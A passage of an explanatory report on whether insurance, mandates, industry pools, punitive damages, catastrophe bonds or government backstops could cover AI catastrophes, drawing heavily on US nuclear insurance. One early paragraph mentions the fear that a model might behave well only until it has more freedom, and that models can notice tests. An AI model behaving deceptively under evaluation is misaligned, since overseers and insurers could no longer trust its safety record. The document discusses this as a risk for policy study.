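A rich developer would also buy the $4 million safeguard without insurance, since it would otherwise pay for the small accidents itself. Anthropic already spends a lot on safety. It reported that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July, according to the *Selling shares* article. It spent more than $7.3 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At that rate, if a third went to research, safety work would use about $290 million of computing a year. That is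 roughly a hundred times the earlier guess of $3 million for all insurance-funded testing, although much of the safety work would not be testing.

An insurer could do more for safety if it covered several developers. The Institute for Law & AI published a version of this argument based on fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects its neighbours, so homeowners spend too little on fire safety, while an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains from every protected house. By the same reasoning, an insurer of several developers could afford safety research that none of them would fund alone. But this would require a single insurer, or a group acting together, to cover most of the developers' smaller losses, which the developers now mostly bear themselves.

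The more serious objection is that the most dangerous failures may not be preceded by smaller ones. If a model behaved well only until it had the freedom to do otherwise, as some alignment researchers fear, its insurer would see years without a claim and lower the premium as the danger grew. Anthropic's admission that models can notice tests makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a boiler, though it does not show that any current model is behaving well only until it has more freedom.

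The objection applies more to some kinds of harm than others. Break-ins by agents can be of any size, so insurers should learn something about large ones from claims for small ones. The summer's incidents were warnings of this kind, and people noticed them. But a weapon made with a model's help might kill thousands of people the first time anyone used it, with no earlier accident for insurers to learn from.

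The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 released little radiation, but insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. American plant operators feared that another accident could ruin the whole industry, and within the year they set up a joint institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers also share a reputation, and Trout argues that a similar AI accident would damage all of them. Insurers have less reason to react to the 2026 incidents than they had in 1979, because they may not have paid any claims.

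## Could mandates, industry pools or government guarantees extend cover to catastrophes?

Many proposals for insuring AI catastrophes start from the example of American nuclear operators, who had compulsory insurance long before Three Mile Island. In the 1950s, insurers were as wary of reactors as they are of frontier AI models now. According to Trout, who works for the AI insurance seller AIUC, electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators must now buy insurance and share the cost of any large accident, and the law caps their liability.

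### Who pays after a nuclear accident

The sums below come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Insurers, under a policy that each plant site must have | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, after the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
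| Surcharge | The same owners, if the first two layers run out | Up to $7.9 million per reactor, about $750 million in total |
| Anything more | Nobody has promised to pay, but Congress must consider further relief | Not fixed |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) adds the first two layers and gets $15.5 billion. Trout et al. describe a third layer that the government pays, but current law is less generous. The original act did promise $500 million of public money, but by the early 1980s the operators' shared payments had replaced it for power reactors.

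Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. Insurers would pay $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so it has a strong reason to care how other companies run their plants. The company that caused the accident would owe the same $100 million per reactor, so the charge gives it only a weak reason to run its own plants safely.

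Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that the Price-Anderson Act provided far too little money for a serious accident, and that collecting most of the premiums afterwards shared the risk unfairly. Congress partly addressed the first complaint in 1988 by raising the shared payment from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. The American scheme would still cover only about an eighth of the cost of an accident like Fukushima, where Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation and clean-up outside the plant would cost about ¥13.5 trillion, or roughly $120 billion.

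Nuclear insurance does pay quickly. When Pennsylvania's governor advised some families to leave the area around Three Mile Island, insurers already had money ready for their living expenses.

### The inspectors behind the insurance

One pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all the first-layer policies. Its *Insurance* page describes the $500 million as a limit for the whole life of a site. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but victims lose nothing by the exclusion because the pool covers what those policies leave out. No such pool exists for the AI model failures that insurers exclude.

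According to Trout, the surcharges that the pool adds when its engineers find problems match the regulator's findings and a private safety index fairly well, so the pool can apparently tell good plants from bad ones. But the money at stake is small. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of $1.1 million in 2025. If premiums at the best and worst plants differ by 40 percent, the gap is about $440,000, which a large reactor earns in about half a day. After inflation, the pool's maximum cover is also little higher than in 1957.

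A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), has more influence over safety. It is a mutual owned by the plant operators. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC began to require at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and it says only NEIL now provides this cover. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a joint inspection body set up after the same accident.

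INPO's inspectors share what they learn with the other operators. Trout describes a company that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO sent the warnings to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs, which no premium discount could have brought about. INPO is probably the best example of insurance helping to pay for safety inspections. A plant needs insurance to operate, the insurer requires INPO membership, and the members fund the inspectors.

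### Did insurers judge the risk better than the government?

Trout uses nuclear power to argue that insurers can price disasters with almost no claims data. In 1975 the government-commissioned Rasmussen Report estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at 1 in 20,000 per year of reactor operation. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' prices that they put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400. Trout writes that a 1992 review of actual incidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

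The 1981 calculation ran roughly like this:

probability = premium × share left after expenses ÷ typical cost of a major claim

The average liability premium was $380,000, expenses took 30 percent, and a major claim would cost between $73 million and $93 million. Those figures put the annual chance of a major claim between about 1 in 350 and 1 in 270. The study then allowed for investment income and refunds, compared the result with property insurance, and settled on 1 in 400, with a range from 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

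This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds, because the premiums were for 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then large American reactors had run for 416 reactor-years and had one such accident, so simple division gives about 1 in 400. A similar estimate from before the accident is a better test. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, calculated 1 in 1,700 for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant itself. That was still about twelve times more pessimistic than the Rasmussen Report, so the insurers did better than the report, but by less than Trout suggests.

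A premium also covers more than expected claims. At 2025 prices, with a $1.1 million premium and a $500 million limit, the same calculation implies a full-limit loss about once in 650 years at each site. Across about 54 sites, that would be one every 12 years, but the country has never had one. The pool refunds part of its premiums after ten years without large losses, and some of the price must reflect caution, so the 1-in-400 figure may well also overstate the risk insurers believed they faced in 1981.

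American reactors have since run for roughly another 4,500 reactor-years without a core melting. The insurers' estimate of 1 meltdown per 400 reactor-years would have implied about 11. Their estimate was probably more accurate for the reactors of the 1970s, since a rate of 1 in 20,000 would have given only about a 2.5 percent chance of any meltdown by 1981. It was much too high for the reactors of later decades, which ran under stricter rules and INPO's inspections.

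### What AI developers lack

Nuclear operators accepted one another's inspectors under conditions that AI developers don't share. Every power reactor needs a federal licence, and federal regulations (eCFR) require each reactor licensed to generate electricity to have both layers of cover. The government can therefore stop an uninsured operator. Nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model in the United States.

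The operators were also not really rivals. Most sold electricity in their own territories, and state regulators let them recover their costs from customers, so they lost nothing by sharing lessons with other utilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and guard their training methods. There are also far fewer frontier developers, so if six of them shared $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion.

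A radiation release starts at a known site and instruments can measure it, so it is fairly easy to write a law that makes one operator liable for every claim. Harm from an AI model may involve a criminal, a deployer and a model provider who dispute which of them was at fault.

Trout attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, a public trust that any one operator could destroy for all of them, and the constant threat of government action. Any one AI developer could clearly destroy public trust in the others too, but peer pressure is weaker among competitors, and the threat of government action depends on politics. AI developers have far more money than electricity companies had in 1979, so they could afford equivalents of NEIL and INPO if someone required them to set these up.

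### One disaster under several proposals

The proposals differ in how much they would pay and in whether they would lead anyone to test more. Suppose a disaster causes $100 billion of damage, the developer responsible can pay $30 billion before going bankrupt, and there are five other frontier developers.

| Arrangement | Insurers or investors | The developer | Other developers | Government | Unpaid |
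|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Compulsory insurance with a $2 billion limit | 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| A $500 million catastrophe bond | 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 69.5 |
| Shared liability among developers, with no cap | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Compulsory insurance plus a full government backstop | 2 | 30 | 0 | 68 | 0 |

### Compulsory insurance for a few developers

Trout proposes a mandate that applies only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need a policy of about $2 billion or more. The insurer could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, failures that spread through many agents, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating, and the developer could not use a captive insurer that covers no one else.

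He contrasts this with a broad mandate requiring many firms to carry about $100 million of cover. He thinks insurers would readily sell that cover, but would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it and wait for claims before assessing the risk. He also expects the richest developers to insure themselves.

He expects the market to refuse the deeper cover. From conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but that few would go much past $500 million. The government would then encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if they didn't.

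A mutual would pay for testing more directly than any of the other proposals. Suppose six developers formed one with a shared $2 billion fund. At the 10 percent cost of capital used earlier, the fund would cost $200 million a year, or about $33 million per developer. If the mutual spent an extra 5 percent of that $200 million on inspections, it would have $10 million a year for them, about three times the earlier guess for all the testing that AI insurance now funds. The mutual could set conditions for membership, as NEIL does, and Trout suggests that developers could lend it engineers.

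The mutual's weakness is that it would cover so little of the damage. In the table, its $2 billion reduces the unpaid damage from $70 billion to $68 billion, and a developer as rich as Anthropic could easily pay that much itself. Nearly all the benefit would have to come from the inspections, and the companies being inspected would own the mutual. Trout and colleagues themselves call such a mutual a "group captive". No single owner controls NEIL, with its 95 reactors, but in a mutual of six developers, two or three large ones could decide how strict the inspections were, and all of them would worry about showing their models to competitors. A government could reserve board seats for outsiders or fund the inspections with a fixed levy that members could not cut.

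In an earlier version of the idea, Trout also proposed changing liability law. A developer would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Its liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue the company that deployed the model. He argues that a cap much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful, and that exclusivity lets insurers commit all their capacity to one policy. But a bank that ran an agent recklessly would owe nothing for its part in a catastrophe, so its own insurer would have no reason to pay for tests that might prevent one.

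### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts can't collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors on the AIUC-led report, proposes collecting them beforehand. When a model causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Developers would also have to carry insurance.

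Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe with $1 trillion of damage, for which nobody could collect compensation. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the model also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a warning accident, a court would have to order the developer to pay $10 billion after that accident for the developer to face the full expected cost.

Punitive damages would give developers a reason to fund work that ordinary insurance leaves underfunded, including research on whether a model has goals its makers did not intend. A safeguard that halved both risks would save the developer $500 million a year in expected punitive damages. The developer would pay for the testing itself, and the compulsory insurance would mostly ensure that it could pay the ordinary damages.

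Punitive damages for near misses would be hard for courts to set, because a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If the catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm, the right award would be $10 billion at a probability of 1 in 1,000, but $100 million at 1 in 100,000. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and a $10 billion award for a $100 million accident would be a hundred times. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. A developer that expects a $10 billion bill for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it, which would deprive insurers of the incident data they need. Trout and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether to expand or limit punitive damages, since limiting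 them would make the risk easier to insure.

### Making the other developers pay

Benjamin Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes a scheme similar to the second layer of nuclear cover. As Trout and colleagues describe it, the developer that caused a catastrophe would pay until it went bankrupt, and the rest of the industry would pay what remained.

In the table, the five other developers owe $70 billion, or $14 billion each. If the careless developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a disaster each year, each of the others expects to lose $14 million a year. Inspections that halved the chance would save the five of them an expected $35 million a year in total. They would therefore have reason to spend up to that much each year on inspecting that one competitor, which they have almost no reason to do today.

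Shared liability would give developers a reason to inspect their rivals but not the power to do it. The careless company could refuse, and competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves, so the law would have to create an inspection body like INPO along with the liability. The liability would have little effect on the careless company itself, which would go bankrupt at the same point as before. A careful developer might reasonably object to a $14 billion bill for a model it never saw, and several bills of that size at once could bankrupt five other companies too. A cap of $158 million per reactor protects nuclear operators from this, but a cap would again leave some damage unpaid.

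### Catastrophe bonds

In a catastrophe bond, investors put money into a trust and receive high interest. If a defined event happens, such as a hurricane of a certain strength, they lose some or all of the money, which pays for the damage. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil have proposed such bonds for extreme AI risk. One attraction is that the interest rate would be a public estimate of the danger, so everybody would see if investors began to demand more to hold one developer's bonds.

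Trout and colleagues doubt the signal would be worth much, because developers know far more about their models than investors do and someone would still have to do a costly assessment before the sale. Bonds are also an expensive way to raise money, since investors must put up every dollar in advance, and bonds account for only about 0.5 percent of the cyber insurance market. If investors wanted an extra 10 percent on a $500 million bond, the developer would pay $50 million a year against an expected loss of $500,000 at a 1 in 1,000 risk, so halving the risk would hardly change the price.

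A bond would fund one assessment when it was sold and little afterwards, although a typical bond lasts about three years and a developer may release several models in that time. Its terms would also have to define an AI catastrophe well enough for a trustee to know when to release the money, which is much harder than using a measured wind speed as the trigger.

### A government backstop

Until September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout writes that earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars had not changed this. After the September 11 attacks, the price of each dollar of terrorism cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back by promising that the government would pay most of a very large loss.

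Under the present rules, insurers must offer terrorism cover. After a certified attack with insured losses above $200 million, each insurer first pays a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion. It charges nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders. The programme has never paid a claim and will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it.

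An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and a $1.2 billion loss would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million. The insurer keeps only a fifth of any loss above its deductible. A test that cut those expected losses by $10 million would save it $2 million, so it has much less reason to pay for the test. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. A copy for AI would compensate victims and keep cover on sale after a disaster, but on its own it would probably reduce testing. (The existing programme would not cover an AI accident, because somebody has to have committed an act of terrorism.)

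A government backstop could instead charge for its protection. Because the government does not need to keep $68 billion ready in advance, the price for a developer could be near the expected cost, which is $68 million a year at a 1 in 1,000 risk. Private insurers would need to charge about $6.8 billion. If the price followed the risk, a developer that halved its risk would save $34 million a year. But the government would have to judge each developer's risk, and a powerful industry would press for a low price. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help set the price but concedes that the method needs considerable work.

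Trout and colleagues add that the government could demand security measures and openness in return for its guarantee. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyber attacks. Taxpayers would then pay for the testing and insurers would use the results. This may be the most sensible division of the work, since private testers lack the classified knowledge such tests need.

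### Pricing, lobbying and public regulation

Critics of every version of compulsory cover object that nobody can price the risk. Trout again replies that insurers can model the dangers they have identified. Life insurers, for example, did fairly well in the Covid-19 pandemic because they already modelled epidemics. Cyber insurers lost about $3 billion to the NotPetya attack of 2017 and still paid out only about a third of their premiums that year. Trout admits that low limits and exclusions contributed to this record. A mandate without exclusions would remove the protection that exclusions gave insurers.

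An insurer can be useful even if it gets the price wrong. Before 2000, people feared that older computers would misread the date. Nobody could have priced that risk well either, but insurers excluded the losses and pressed their customers to repair their systems.

Another worry is that insurers would lobby for weaker liability. Trout replies that victims' lawyers lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. The point about courts doesn't address lobbying of legislatures. A mutual would be a different kind of lobbyist because the developers would own it, and it could oppose a new law in the name of safety.

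Insurance might also become an excuse not to regulate. Anton Leicht raised a similar concern about private governance in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (2025). Trout accepts that this danger is real but argues that private and public rules can support each other. The nuclear case partly supports him. The government kept its own inspectors at every plant, and INPO could threaten to report a company to a regulator that could close it. Insurance without such a regulator would be much weaker than the nuclear system.

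### Audits required by law

A legislature can also require the audit directly. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The developer would presumably pay, as companies do for most legally required audits. An annual audit is likely to examine whether a developer follows its own published safety rules and whether its records support its claims. This overlaps only partly with testing the model. If six developers each paid $2 million, the audits would bring in $12 million a year, four times the earlier guess for insurance. They would also apply to the companies that insurance barely affects.

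Two Californian bills from 2025 deal with AI auditors. One, AB 1405, would require them to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and take complaints about misconduct. The bill would not require anyone to buy an audit, but it would give the state a role in overseeing auditors, which AIUC now does alone for its own standard, AIUC-1.

Under an early version of SB 813, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury and damage. Certification would be voluntary. Developers would pay the certifying body, which would test what its approved plan specified. This scheme draws on an idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire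 one.

A licensed verifier has reason to be strict because it could lose its licence for passing a dangerous model, and an insurer because it pays the claims. But if a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer's liability insurer expects fewer claims and has less reason to pay for further tests. An audit without that protection, as AB 1405 assumes, would give underwriters evidence that they don't have to pay for.

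None of the three measures appears to require insurance, and no law in force in December 2026 appears to make a frontier developer buy it. The closest rules concern self-driving cars. California requires companies testing them to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission left that requirement out of the AI liability law it proposed in 2022, and withdrew the proposal in 2025.
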